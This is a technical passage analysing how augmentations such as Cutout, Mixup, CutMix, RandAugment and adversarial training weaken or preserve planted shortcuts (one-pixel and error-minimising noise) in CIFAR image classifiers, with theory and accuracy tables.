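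Which of these happens depends on how fast the network learns each one. Early in training, the network learns a feature at a rate proportional to the number of images that contain it, because each of those images pushes the filters in the same direction. It memorises a noise patch at a rate proportional to the squared length of the noise vector, since the patch occurs in only one image. Oh and Yun assume a strict order, from fastest to slowest: common features, strong noise, rare features, weak noise, extremely rare features.

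Under plain training, the network learns the common features and then fits the remaining images by memorising their strong noise. The loss on those images becomes small before the network learns the rare features, leaving little gradient to learn them afterwards. On new images with rare or extremely rare features, the network does no better than chance. Cutout deletes a fixed number of patches, fewer than half, from each image. Some copies of each image then lack the strong noise, and from those copies the network can learn a rare feature faster than it can memorise the remaining noise. It still memorises the weak noise before it learns extremely rare features, because that noise fills too many patches for Cutout to delete at once. With CutMix, the network learns common, rare and extremely rare features. At the minimum of the CutMix loss, every patch of every training image with a given label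 contributes equally to the output, regardless of how rare the feature or how strong the noise is.

The theorems imply that if common, rare and extremely rare features occur in 80%, 15% and 5% of images, plain training classifies about 90% of new images correctly, because the model guesses on 20% of them and gets half right. Cutout reaches about 97.5% and CutMix nearly 100%. Oh and Yun's simulation with these frequencies did not meet all of their technical assumptions, but the three methods still learned the features that the theory predicts.

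The mechanism closely resembles the explanation for OPS: learning a fast cue lowers the loss and leaves little signal for learning slower features, so deleting the cue from some images can help the network learn them. But the theorems do not cover planted shortcuts. In the theoretical model, noise is independent of the label and differs from image to image, whereas a planted shortcut predicts the label and recurs throughout its class. It would therefore count as a very common feature, which all three methods learn. Each image in the theoretical model also contains only one feature, so a shortcut and an object never compete in the same image. The test images follow the same distribution as the training images, so the theoretical model does not include cues that disappear at test time.

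The network also cannot tell where in the image a patch was, because it applies the same filters to every patch and adds up the results. This is another obstacle, since OPS depends heavily on position. Nor can the data model represent whole-image noise, because it confines each label-dependent feature to a single patch. Extending the analysis to OPS would require a second label-dependent patch in every training image, absent at test time, and a network that takes position into account. One setting that satisfies Oh and Yun's assumptions deletes two of eight patches. A planted patch would then be missing from a quarter of the augmented copies, the same rate at which Cutout hides a central pixel on CIFAR-10.

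## Mixup and CutMix, which blend images and labels

Mixup and CutMix combine two training images and blend their labels to match, whereas Cutout leaves the label unchanged. Noise that covers the whole image can still predict the label after Mixup, even though Mixup changes every pixel, because it blends the noise and the label in the same proportion.

### The two formulas

A label can be written as a list of ten numbers, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Mixup takes images x_A and x_B, with labels y_A and y_B, and trains on

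x̃ = λx_A + (1 − λ)x_B, with the label ỹ = λy_A + (1 − λ)y_B.

With λ = 0.7, Mixup blends 70% of a cat image with 30% of a truck image and labels the result 70% cat and 30% truck. It draws λ at random from Beta(α, α), a distribution between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on the Mixup strength α. At α = 1, all values of λ are equally likely. At α = 0.2, one image makes up at least 90% of the blend about two thirds of the time.

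Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, objected that Mixup images look unnatural and are ambiguous at every point, while Cutout wastes the pixels it blanks out. Their method pastes a rectangle from one image into the other:

x̃ = M ⊙ x_A + (1 − M) ⊙ x_B, with the label ỹ = λy_A + (1 − λ)y_B.

Here M is a mask with zeros inside the rectangle and ones elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The procedure for each pair is:

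1. Draw λ between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.
2. Choose a random centre and place a rectangle around it, with the proportions of the image and a fraction 1 − λ of its area.
3. Cut off any part that extends past the border, and fill the rest with the same region of image B.
4. Reset λ to the fraction of image A that is still visible, and blend the labels with this value.

After clipping at the image border, the CutMix patch covers about 32% of the image on average. It replaces a central pixel about half of the time and a corner pixel about one time in eight, so it hides a given pixel more often than Cutout does.

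Cutout, Mixup and CutMix perform about equally well on clean data. When Yun and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10, its error fell from 3.85% to 3.10% with Cutout, 3.09% with Mixup and 2.88% with CutMix. Large differences between the methods on shortcut data must therefore come from what they do to the shortcut.

### Why a constant cue survives Mixup

Suppose the protector has added a perturbation δ_A to image A and δ_B to image B. The blend is then

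λ(x_A + δ_A) + (1 − λ)(x_B + δ_B) = [λx_A + (1 − λ)x_B] + [λδ_A + (1 − λ)δ_B].

Mixup blends the perturbations in the same proportion as the labels. Class-wise noise has only ten patterns. Suppose that for each class *k* some weighted sum of the pixel values gives 1 for that class's pattern and 0 for the other nine patterns and the photographs. For a blend of images A and B, this sum gives the mixed label's entry for class *k*, which is λ if only A belongs to the class, 1 − λ if only B does, and 1 if both do. The same is true of any linear function that gives the exact label for every published image, because its value on a blend is the same blend of its values on the two images. So Mixup can change the whole image and leave a global shortcut as predictive as before.

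An exact fit is a stronger condition than linear separability, which only requires the correct class to get the highest score. In ordinary training the highest score is enough, because the network can raise it until the loss is close to zero. Under Mixup, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of class *k* is p_k − ỹ_k, which is zero only when the network's probability matches the proportion in the label. A network that recognises both classes from their noise but can't tell how much of each is present does best by predicting half and half. If λ is uniform, this prediction is off by 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.01 for a confident correct answer in ordinary training. The larger error leaves enough gradient for the network to learn about the objects, whose visibility in the blend also indicates λ.

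Mixup should therefore weaken a cue whose strength varies from image to image and spare one that is constant within its class. *For Better or For Worse?* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) proves something close to this for training methods that soften the labels. These include Mixup and label smoothing, which replaces the 1 in each label with a slightly smaller number. For linear models and two classes, such training learns only the features with the lowest variance, while standard training can also learn features that vary more. For nonlinear models, the paper proves a weaker result, a lower limit on the Mixup loss that depends on how much the model's output varies.

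They conclude that Mixup can make a model less robust to spurious correlations, and experiments on image benchmarks with added shortcuts supported this. This is a problem for anyone using Mixup to reduce a model's reliance on a planted shortcut, because such a cue usually varies much less than the appearance of an object such as a cat.

Whether a model can fit the blends also depends on how the classes are arranged. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a dataset on which models can nearly minimise the Mixup loss yet fail on the original points. Blends can conflict with the original labels if, for example, a truck image lies halfway between two cat images. An equal blend of the cats is then identical to the truck image but has the label "cat". Class-wise noise avoids this conflict as long as no class's pattern is a blend of the others, and such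 a blend is very unlikely among ten patterns of 3,072 numbers each.

### One pixel and two pixels under Mixup

A single pixel gives only a rough indication of λ. Suppose the shortcut pixel for cats is white (brightness 1) and the other photograph has brightness *b* at the same position. The blended pixel then has brightness λ + (1 − λ)*b*. A value of 0.6 could mean λ = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2, or λ = 1/3 and *b* = 0.4, or it could come from two photographs of other classes that are fairly bright at that point. Comparing the pixel with its neighbours would give a better estimate, but that contrast also varies between images.

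This fits the moderate gain that Wu and colleagues measured. Mixup raised clean test accuracy from 15.56% to 33.13% for OPS and from 19.58% to 38.18% for EM noise, while the same procedure on clean data gave 94.75%. Unlike Cutout, Mixup helped about equally against the two cues, but it didn't recover most of the lost accuracy in either case. *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* reports nearly the same accuracy for OPS, 34.88%. But on CIFAR-100, Mixup raised accuracy under OPS only from 11.69% to 12.59%, so even this partial effect depends on the dataset.

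The gain disappears when the protector changes a second pixel. Wu and colleagues then measured 9.99% accuracy under Mixup, which is chance level, and about the same with three and four pixels. Under standard training, the second pixel made almost no difference (accuracy was still 15.24%), so it must strengthen the shortcut in a way that matters mainly under Mixup.

A likely reason is that two pixels indicate λ much better than one. If one is white and the other black, and the second photograph has the same brightness *b* at both positions, their blended values are λ + (1 − λ)*b* and (1 − λ)*b*, which differ by exactly λ. Two pixels of the same colour help less, but averaging two independent estimates still halves the variance. If Chidambaram and Ge's argument applies here, training with Mixup should favour the pair of pixels over the more variable object. That would also explain why accuracy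 with two pixels was lower under Mixup than without it, although a five-point difference is only weak evidence.

Redundancy may also contribute, because ordinary crops sometimes push one pixel out of the frame and a second can replace it. Wu and colleagues report only the final accuracies, which don't separate the two explanations. Testing pairs of pixels with fixed colours and positions would separate them. If the estimate of λ matters most, a white and a black pixel side by side should survive Mixup better than two white ones.

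### What CutMix hides

For noise that covers the whole image, CutMix preserves the match between cue and label almost as well as Mixup. Image A's noise fills a fraction λ of the picture and image B's noise fills the rest, and the label has the same proportions because of the reset in step 4. A ResNet-18 averages its features over all positions before the last layer, so if the noise provides about the same evidence everywhere, the average matches the label's proportions. The noise also keeps its full strength inside each region, whereas Mixup makes both perturbations fainter.

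CutMix leaves each image's shortcut pixel either visible or hidden, but mixes the labels in proportion to area. If a patch from a truck image covers 30% of a cat photograph, the label is 70% cat and 30% truck. The cat's pixel is visible if it lies outside the patch, and the truck's if it lies inside, so both pixels, one or neither may be visible. If only the cat's pixel is visible, the network has to recognise the truck from the patch to account for the other 30% of the label. If neither is visible, it has to recognise both objects. Even when both are visible, they give no information about the 70:30 split. In most blends, therefore, the network can't minimise the loss using the pixels alone, and CutMix should weaken OPS far more than EM noise.

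*Semantic Deep Hiding* includes the direct test (clean test accuracy in %):

| Training images | Standard | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 94.59 | 94.96 | 94.77 |
| CIFAR-10, EM noise | 10.10 | 16.82 | 15.39 |
| CIFAR-10, OPS | 16.53 | 34.88 | 83.91 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 75.82 | 77.07 | 76.32 |
| CIFAR-100, OPS | 11.69 | 12.59 | 64.25 |

The prediction holds on both datasets. CutMix recovers most of the accuracy lost to OPS but little of that lost to EM noise. On OPS it is still about six points behind Cutout, even though it hides the pixel more often. One possible reason is that a CutMix blend often contains the pixel of at least one of its two classes, which still predicts part of the label, whereas Cutout leaves no planted cue when it covers the pixel. These results come from a single laboratory, which found Cutout much more effective against OPS than Wu and colleagues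 did, so the 83.91% may be too high.

Research on backdoor attacks gives independent support. An attacker adds a small patch to training images of one class so that the trained network assigns any image with the patch to that class. The attack's success rate therefore directly measures reliance on a local cue. In *DP-InstaHide* (2021), with the patch on every training image of the target class, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time after ordinary training, 99.8% with Mixup and 14.1% with CutMix.

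Accuracy on images without the patch was 85.3% with Mixup and 94.2% with CutMix. The Mixup figure is about what a network would score if it got one of ten classes entirely wrong and classified the others normally. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) found the same pattern. When the whole class had the patch, the attack success rate was 100% under both ordinary training and Mixup, and 36% under CutMix. The patch, which contains several pixels, thus survived Mixup completely, as the two-pixel shortcut did. When only 10% of the class had the patch, the rate was 57% under ordinary training, 42% under Mixup and 23% under CutMix, so Mixup helps somewhat when most images in the class have no cue.

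Yun and colleagues saw a related difference when they used a classifier's internal responses to locate birds in ordinary photographs. This method works poorly if the classifier responds only to a small part of the bird. For a ResNet-50, localisation accuracy was 49.41% after ordinary training, 49.30% with Mixup, 52.78% with Cutout and 54.81% with CutMix. They concluded that Mixup tends to make a classifier concentrate on small regions, although with another network Mixup improved bird localisation by more than four points.

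### Conflicting results for EM noise

Published results for EM noise under Mixup range from almost no recovery to more than half of the lost accuracy. All of those in the table are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (clean test accuracy in %):

| Study | Form of noise | Standard | Mixup | Passes through the data | Initial learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Sample-wise | 19.93 | 58.51 | 60 | 0.025 |
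| Huang and colleagues | Class-wise | 16.42 | 17.63 | 60 | 0.025 |
| Wu and colleagues | Probably sample-wise | 19.58 | 38.18 | 200 | 0.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Probably sample-wise | 24.17 | 27.22 | 200 | 0.5 |

The form of the noise makes the largest difference. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, Mixup added 39 points against sample-wise noise and about one point against class-wise noise, as the argument about constant cues predicts. Class-wise noise is identical throughout its class, so its strength in a blend indicates λ accurately. Sample-wise noise seems to work partly in combination with the image it was made for, and Mixup probably disturbs that combination by adding a second image and making the noise fainter.

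Their other results show that blending alone does not explain Mixup's benefit. CutMix, which also blends the labels, reached only 22.40% for sample-wise noise and 16.19% for class-wise noise. Fast AutoAugment, a fixed mixture of colour changes, rotations and Cutout, reached 42.70% and 22.89%. Every method did worse against class-wise noise, and only Mixup and Fast AutoAugment helped much against sample-wise noise.

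If all three studies used sample-wise noise, the form of the noise can't explain the differences between them. Wu and colleagues probably did use it, and Zhu and colleagues' standard accuracy of 24.17% is close to the 24.56% that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured for that form. But training differed a great deal, and the gain from Mixup shrinks from 39 to 19 to 3 points as training gets longer or the learning rate higher. Perhaps a network needs many passes to learn to estimate λ from variable noise, and 60 passes at a low learning rate are too few. Three studies are not enough to establish this, particularly since each laboratory also generated its own noise.

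Mixup strength is another possible cause. Wu and colleagues used the default settings of the original Mixup paper, while Huang and colleagues don't state their value of α. A small α would leave most images nearly unmixed and the shortcut nearly intact, which could turn a large gain into a small one. Training on one fixed set of noisy images while varying only α and the schedule would settle the matter. For now, someone using Mixup against sample-wise EM noise could expect anywhere from about 27% to 59% accuracy, and even the upper figure is more than 35 points below normal.

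*Semantic Deep Hiding* reports 16.82% with Mixup, about ten points below this range. Its noise was unusually strong even under standard training, which gave 10.10%, or chance level. That result is closer to those usually seen with class-wise noise, but especially effective sample-wise noise could also produce it.

### Other whole-image noises

The most complete comparison comes from Zhu and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-18 on eight kinds of whole-image noise with each of the three augmentations. All 24 results are below 28% (clean test accuracy in %):

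| Noise | Standard | Cutout | CutMix | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | 94.45 | 95.53 | 96.43 | 95.83 |
| EM | 24.17 | 22.90 | 24.08 | 27.22 |
| Neural tangent attack (NTGA) | 23.11 | 17.65 | 25.53 | 19.04 |
| Autoregressive (AR) | 17.41 | 12.84 | 16.20 | 16.24 |
| Robust EM (REM) | 22.94 | 26.49 | 24.44 | 18.74 |
| Stable (SEM) | 14.78 | 14.25 | 15.39 | 15.06 |
| Game-theoretic (GUE) | 12.04 | 13.98 | 20.01 | 12.13 |
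| Transferable (TUE) | 11.25 | 11.01 | 10.95 | 11.26 |
| Low mutual information (MI-UE) | 9.95 | 10.13 | 10.17 | 10.78 |

Averaged over the eight noises, Mixup lowered accuracy by 0.6 points and Cutout by 0.8, while CutMix raised it by 1.4. The largest single gain was eight points, for CutMix on game-theoretic noise. The Cutout and CutMix results are unsurprising because both methods leave whole-image noise in place. Mixup's results are more informative because Mixup alters the noise at every pixel.

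The derivation for class-wise patterns does not cover autoregressive noise, which is not linearly separable and differs in every image. However, the filter for class A gives zero on class A's noise. Applied to a blend of noise from classes A and B, it gives (1 − λ) times its response to B's noise, so the response shrinks as A's share grows. A network that already uses such filters could therefore estimate the proportions from the size of the responses. The estimate would be rough because the photographs also produce responses, but it is apparently good enough for the network to keep relying on the noise, since accuracy with Mixup was slightly lower than without it.

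These results also suggest that Mixup does not always break cues that vary between images. Autoregressive noise varies from image to image, as sample-wise EM noise does, but Mixup did not help against autoregressive noise and added only three points against EM noise. If training is long enough, a varying cue can apparently survive Mixup. The large gain that Huang and colleagues saw may be the exception.

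### Rare features

*The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* (2023) offers a more favourable theory of Mixup. It proves, for a simplified network and dataset, that Mixup can help a network learn rare features, which occur in only a few images, alongside common ones. The benefit arises mostly early in training, so the trainer can switch Mixup off after a while without losing the rare features. The network then learns the common features better, because blending with rare features and noise no longer slows it down.

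This advice could backfire for planted shortcuts. A shortcut present in every training image of its class is about as common as a feature can be, so switching Mixup off should help the network learn the shortcut faster too. The proof guarantees that the network never forgets the rare features, but a network can retain a feature and stop relying on it. Training on clean images first did not protect Wu and colleagues' network from the one-pixel shortcut. Like Oh and Yun's results on Cutout and CutMix, the theorem does not cover a cue that disappears at test time.

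### Artefacts of mixing

Blending also adds artefacts that were in neither photograph, such as semi-transparent overlaps in Mixup and straight edges in CutMix. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022), in *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification*, tested whether networks confuse such artefacts with real features. They cut CIFAR-10 test images into a 4 × 4 grid, shuffled the pieces, and measured how concentrated the additional errors were in a single class. Networks trained without Mixup or CutMix mostly classified the shuffled images as trucks, presumably because trucks have strong horizontal and vertical edges. The concentration index was 2.82 for these networks, 2.40 with Mixup and 0.31 with CutMix.

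CutMix images contain straight edges whatever their label, so an edge becomes poor evidence for "truck". An augmentation can therefore weaken a cue by adding it to images of every class, as well as by removing it from the class it indicates. However, the effect is specific to the artefact. When Marcu and Prügel-Bennett covered parts of the test images with black rectangles, the index was 1.25 for ordinary networks, 0.47 with Mixup and 2.20 with CutMix. CutMix training thus made networks more likely to associate a black rectangle with one particular class.

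Marcu and Prügel-Bennett also showed that Mixup can work without blending the labels of two classes. They mixed CIFAR-10 images with CIFAR-100 images, kept only the CIFAR-10 label, and gave the CIFAR-10 image the larger weight on average. Accuracy was 94.70%, against 94.18% when both images came from CIFAR-10. The reverse experiment, with CIFAR-100 as the task, lowered accuracy from 74.68% to 72.36%. Mixing in greyscale pictures of clothing lowered it to 66.40% with Mixup but hardly changed it with CutMix (74.19% to 74.06%). They take this as evidence that the kind of change matters more than its size.

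A trainer with protected images could also mix them with outside pictures that contain no shortcut. Under Mixup, this would probably help less than ordinary blending. The planted noise would be fainter, but no other noise would compete with it and the label would belong entirely to the noise's class, so the network would only have to detect the noise, without estimating λ. CutMix with outside pictures would cover a shortcut pixel in some of the images and leave the label unchanged, as Cutout does.

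## RandAugment and its changes of geometry and colour

RandAugment rotates, shifts or recolours the whole picture and keeps the label, without covering part of the picture or blending it with another. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, it weakened the one-pixel shortcut considerably more than it weakened EM noise, even though both EM noise and RandAugment's changes affect the whole image.

### The algorithm

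Earlier automatic augmentation methods ran a costly search for the probability and strength of each operation, with more than 30 values to set. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019), in *RandAugment*, reduced these to two: N, the number of operations per image, and M, a strength that all operations share. Each time an image comes up in training, the method has two steps:

1. Draw N operations from a list of 14. Every operation is equally likely in every draw, so the same one can come up twice.
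2. Apply them one after another at strength M, on a scale from 0 to 10.

Five of RandAugment's 14 operations are geometric and move pixels: rotation, horizontal and vertical shear, and horizontal and vertical translation. Eight others change pixel values. Four of these adjust brightness, contrast, colour saturation and sharpness. Auto-contrast stretches the values to the full range, equalise spreads them evenly across that range, posterise reduces the number of distinct values, and solarise inverts all values above a threshold. The remaining operation, identity, leaves the image unchanged.

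Nine of the 14 operations don't move any pixels, so the probability that an image undergoes no geometric change is (9/14)ᴺ. RandAugment therefore applies at least one geometric operation to 59% of images when N = 2 and to 73% when N = 3.

The geometric operations also raise accuracy on clean data the most. When Cubuk and colleagues added single operations to random subsets of the list, rotation raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 1.3 points on average and each shear by 0.9. Most colour operations made almost no difference, and posterise lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. An operation that improves clean accuracy does not necessarily reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts.

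### Uncertain settings

Wu and colleagues say they used the default settings from the original papers, but they give neither N nor M. The RandAugment paper has no setting for a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, Cubuk and colleagues used N = 3 and found that M = 4 and M = 5 worked best for two Wide-ResNets, while other networks needed higher values of M. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they chose N = 2 and M = 9.

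Another possible setting is the default in a widely used library, given in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.autoaugment*. It also has N = 2 and M = 9, but the library's scale runs to 30, so 9 is less than a third of the maximum. The table converts the three settings into actual changes to a 32 × 32 image, assuming that the library's maximum values apply to all three.

| Setting | Images with a geometric operation | Rotation | Translation | Brightness change |
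|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, N = 3, M = 4 or 5 of 10 | 73% | 12° or 15° | 5 or 7 pixels | 36% or 45% |
| ImageNet, N = 2, M = 9 of 10 | 59% | 27° | 13 pixels | 81% |
| PyTorch default, N = 2, M = 9 of 30 | 59% | 9° | 4 pixels | 27% |

The strongest setting moves the picture about three times as far as the weakest, so it matters which one Wu and colleagues used. The CIFAR-10 recipe of Cubuk and colleagues includes Cutout by default, but Wu and colleagues list RandAugment with and without Cutout separately, so they presumably omitted it from the plain version.

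### Accuracy under RandAugment

Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each version of the images (clean test accuracy in %):

| Training images | Standard | Cutout | RandAugment | RandAugment + Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.01 | 94.77 | 94.91 | 94.86 |
| OPS | 15.56 | 61.68 | 71.18 | 79.70 |
| EM noise | 19.58 | 25.83 | 51.66 | 36.26 |

RandAugment alone recovered about 70% of the accuracy lost to OPS and about 43% of that lost to EM noise. In both cases it recovered more than Cutout or Mixup alone.

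### What happens to a single pixel

OPS depends on a constant position and colour, and RandAugment can change both. OPS weakened much more when Wu and colleagues varied the position than when they varied the colour.

The colour operations have a limited effect on the pixel. Its three colour values are each 0 or 1, the ends of the scale, so brightening the image or raising its contrast can't push them any further. Auto-contrast and equalise also leave them roughly in place. Darkening does change the pixel, but at PyTorch's default it only lowers a value of 1 to 0.73, which is still unusual if the rest of the image darkens too.

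Solarise is the exception. It turns a channel value of 1 into 0 and leaves 0 unchanged, so all eight possible shortcut colours become black. The pixel stays in its usual place, but its colour no longer distinguishes the classes. With N = 2, RandAugment applies Solarise to about 14% of images.

Geometric operations move the shortcut pixel and sometimes delete it. PyTorch's default is nearest-neighbour resampling, in which each pixel of the new image copies the closest pixel of the old one. After a rotation, some old pixels appear twice and others not at all. A rotation by an angle θ removes a share of 2(1 − cos θ)(1 − sin θ) of the old pixels, or about 2% at 9° and 12% at 27°. Bilinear resampling, the alternative, averages neighbouring pixels, so it rarely removes the shortcut pixel completely but can spread it over as many as four pixels, each with a quarter of its contrast.

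### Why ordinary crops are not enough

One objection to this explanation is that standard training already moves the pixel through random crops and mirror flips, and OPS still works. If movement broke the shortcut, RandAugment should have had little left to break.

The explanation is probably how far the pixel moves. A crop with a four-pixel margin shifts the image by at most four pixels in each direction, so the shortcut pixel always falls within a square of 9 × 9 positions or its mirror image. An oddly coloured pixel in that region is still good evidence of the class. Larger translations, rotations and shears widen each class's region until the regions overlap. Unlike a crop, rotation and shear also move pixels by different amounts in different parts of the image.

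RandAugment also pushes the pixel out of the frame more often. Crops alone can only remove a pixel within four pixels of an edge, and the OPS search seems mostly to pick positions farther in. Translating the image by another four pixels makes it possible to remove a pixel within eight pixels of an edge, which covers 75% of all positions. With 13-pixel translations, a pixel at any position can be removed.

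Even if only 4% of the training images lacked the pixel, they would supply nearly four fifths of the training signal, by the same arithmetic as for Cutout.

Wu and colleagues did not test the geometric and colour operations separately, so the relative importance of the two groups is unknown. At the stronger settings, geometry probably accounts for most of the effect. At PyTorch's default, the movements are small, and solarise may contribute a good deal. Training one model on OPS images with only the five geometric operations, and another with only the other nine, would separate the two effects.

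### Two to four pixels

RandAugment is less effective against the shortcut when the shortcut has more pixels. Wu and colleagues measured 46.45% accuracy with two pixels, 34.66% with three and 33.51% with four. As with Cutout, part of the decline must come from the cue becoming stronger.

Another reason may be that several pixels form a pattern, while a single pixel has only its colour and its position in the frame. A translation moves the pixels together, so the distance and direction between them stay the same. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so it can recognise the pattern wherever it lands.

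Cutout and RandAugment should therefore disrupt different pairs of pixels. A 9° rotation hardly changes the arrangement of two neighbouring pixels, but it shifts two pixels that are ten pixels apart by about 1.6 pixels relative to each other. Neighbouring pixels should therefore be the stronger cue under RandAugment. Under Cutout, distant pixels should be the stronger cue, because a single mask rarely hides both pixels in a distant pair.

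The four-pixel results also suggest that RandAugment and Cutout work differently. Accuracy with four pixels was 33.51% under RandAugment, 20.15% under Cutout and 9.71% under standard training. A Cutout mask almost never hides all four pixels, but a single rotation or colour change affects all of them.

### The partial effect on whole-image noise

RandAugment leaves the noise spread across the whole image but distorts its fine pattern. Crops and flips keep neighbouring pixels next to each other in the same row or column, but rotations and shears do not, so a filter that responds to the noise in an upright picture may respond less after a rotation or shear. Small rotations alone are probably not enough to overcome the noise, because Huang and colleagues already included random rotation in their standard training and EM noise still held accuracy to about 20%.

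Colour operations differ in their effect on noise. Changing the brightness multiplies the photograph and the noise by the same factor, so the noise is as strong relative to the picture as before, except where values are cut off at the ends of the scale. Changing the contrast does much the same. Solarise reverses the sign of the noise wherever the picture is bright, because 1 − (x + δ) = (1 − x) − δ. Equalise magnifies differences between common brightness levels and compresses the others.

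How much noise posterise removes depends on its strength. At M = 9 on the 10-point scale, it leaves 16 levels per colour channel, spaced 16 brightness steps apart. This often removes noise of at most 8 steps. At PyTorch's default strength, it leaves 128 levels, and most of the noise remains.

The network can adapt to such distortions if the noise is simple enough. Class-wise noise has only ten patterns, and each appears in thousands of images, distorted in many ways. Sample-wise noise already differs from image to image, and distortion makes it even more varied. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that Fast AutoAugment, which also rotates and recolours images, helped much more against sample-wise noise than against class-wise noise.

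Another of their experiments supports this more directly. They made two sets of class-wise patterns and randomly gave each image a pattern from one of them. Accuracy under standard training was 25.41%, not much higher than with a single set, but Fast AutoAugment raised it to 56.20%. A second pattern per class apparently made the noise much less resistant to augmentation. Wu and colleagues probably used sample-wise noise, so their 51.66% may well overstate how well RandAugment would work against class-wise noise.

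Huang and colleagues also tested Fast AutoAugment on class-wise noise confined to a patch at a random position, with the same limit on contrast throughout (clean test accuracy in %):

| Area with noise | Standard | Fast AutoAugment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 87.23 | 90.66 | 3.43 |
| 16 × 16 | 19.19 | 36.69 | 17.50 |
| 24 × 24 | 26.42 | 50.60 | 24.18 |
| 32 × 32 (whole image) | 16.42 | 22.89 | 6.47 |

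The smallest patch is too weak a shortcut to be informative. Among the other three, whole-image noise lost the least of its effect, as one would expect if cues that cover more of the image are harder to disrupt. But the gain was larger for the 24 × 24 patch than for the 16 × 16 patch. Huang and colleagues suspect that the operations are less likely to affect smaller patches, but that would not explain why whole-image noise was the most resistant. Fast AutoAugment also includes Cutout, so the experiment does not isolate the effects of changing geometry and colour.

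RandAugment's operations act on the whole image, but they affect both local and global cues. They break the one-pixel shortcut more thoroughly, probably because that shortcut relies on a pixel's position, which the geometric operations change. The share of the image that an augmentation alters is therefore a poor predictor of which shortcuts it weakens.

### Why Cutout helps against one cue and hurts against the other

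Adding Cutout to RandAugment raised accuracy under OPS by 8.5 points and lowered it under EM noise by 15.4 points. Accuracy rose under OPS because the masks create more images without the pixel. The loss under EM noise is puzzling, since adding Cutout changed accuracy on clean images by only 0.05 points and Cutout alone gave a small improvement against EM noise.

One possible explanation is that Cutout hides more of the evidence for the object than of the evidence for the noise. A mask over a cat's head removes much of the evidence for "cat" but leaves plenty of noise in the rest of the picture. Under standard training this matters little, because the network relies on the noise anyway. RandAugment makes the noise less reliable and brings the two cues closer to balance, so hiding part of the object could shift the network back towards the noise. If so, accuracy under EM noise should fall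 steadily as the mask gets larger.

The difference could also be due to chance, since Wu and colleagues report no repeated runs. A gap of 15 points is large compared with the usual variation under standard training, but results may vary more when neither cue clearly dominates. Published results for Mixup against EM noise, for example, range from 27% to 59%. The two runs may also have differed in settings that the paper doesn't report. Researchers should repeat the runs with several random seeds before trying to explain the reversal further.

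### Searched policies

*AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) uses a search to choose the operations. A controller network proposes a policy, a small classifier trains with it on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the classifier's accuracy on held-out images is the controller's reward. After about 15,000 proposals, the search combines the five best policies into a final one with 25 pairs of operations. Each operation has its own probability and strength, and every training image goes through one randomly chosen pair.

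The result depends on the dataset. For CIFAR-10 the search selected mostly colour operations and rarely shears, while for photographs of house numbers it often selected shears and inversion. Based on the probabilities in PyTorch's versions of these policies, about 18% of CIFAR-10 images receive a geometric operation, compared with 63% of house-number images. RandAugment applies geometric operations at the same rate on every dataset. *Learning Optimal Data Augmentation Policies via Bayesian Optimization for Image Classification Tasks* (2019) reports another CIFAR-10 search that also selected more colour operations than geometric ones, but by a smaller margin (28 to 20).

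If moving the pixel is what weakens OPS, AutoAugment's CIFAR-10 policy should be less effective against it than RandAugment. A test would have to leave out Cutout, which AutoAugment's standard recipe applies afterwards, because Cutout alone hides the pixel in some images.

Searching for a new policy on protected images could make the problem worse. If the held-out images also contain the shortcut, a network that relies on it will classify them almost perfectly, and the search will favour augmentations that leave the shortcut intact. Tuning RandAugment's N and M on such images has the same problem. The trainer would need clean images for validation or a different criterion, such as choosing the augmentations that raise the training loss most.

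## Adversarial training as a global augmentation

Adversarial training looks for the small change to each image that most increases the training loss, then trains on the changed image. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, it had the opposite effect to Cutout and RandAugment on the two engineered shortcuts. It undid nearly all the damage from EM noise but left the one-pixel shortcut (OPS) at least as strong as before. Wu and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training being a global augmentation, which they say weakens global shortcuts. But EM noise is also faint, while the OPS pixel is conspicuous, so the result could equally depend on how much each shortcut changes the pixels it affects.

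### The algorithm

Adversarial training solves a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

This is the objective for EM noise with the inner minimum replaced by a maximum. The protector looks for noise that makes the image easy to classify, and the trainer looks for noise that makes it hard. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, write both searches as one procedure, projected gradient descent, with only the sign of the step reversed. With the settings of Wu and colleagues, the trainer's version runs as follows for every image in every pass through the data:

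1. Keep the network fixed and compute how the loss depends on each of the 3,072 pixel values.
2. Move each value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Cut back any total change larger than 8/255.
4. After ten rounds of steps 1 to 3, update the network's parameters on the perturbed image.

Four steps in the same direction are enough to reach the limit. The other six let the search correct values whose best direction has since changed. Each step needs its own gradient computation, so training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual.

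Step 2 uses only the sign of the gradient, so nearly every value moves by the full 2/255, including those that barely affect the loss. In this sense the augmentation is global. Cutout, Mixup and RandAugment draw their changes at random, whereas an adversarial perturbation depends on what the current network responds to and keeps changing as the network learns. Those three methods can also change a pixel by its whole range, while adversarial training with this budget changes it by about 3% at most.

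### Why faint noise fails

Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images with EM noise. It classified 19.58% of clean test images correctly after standard training and 83.02% after adversarial training. Adversarial training on clean images gave 82.72%, so the noise no longer had a measurable effect. When the model was trained on OPS images instead, its accuracy was 15.56% after standard training and 11.08% after adversarial training.

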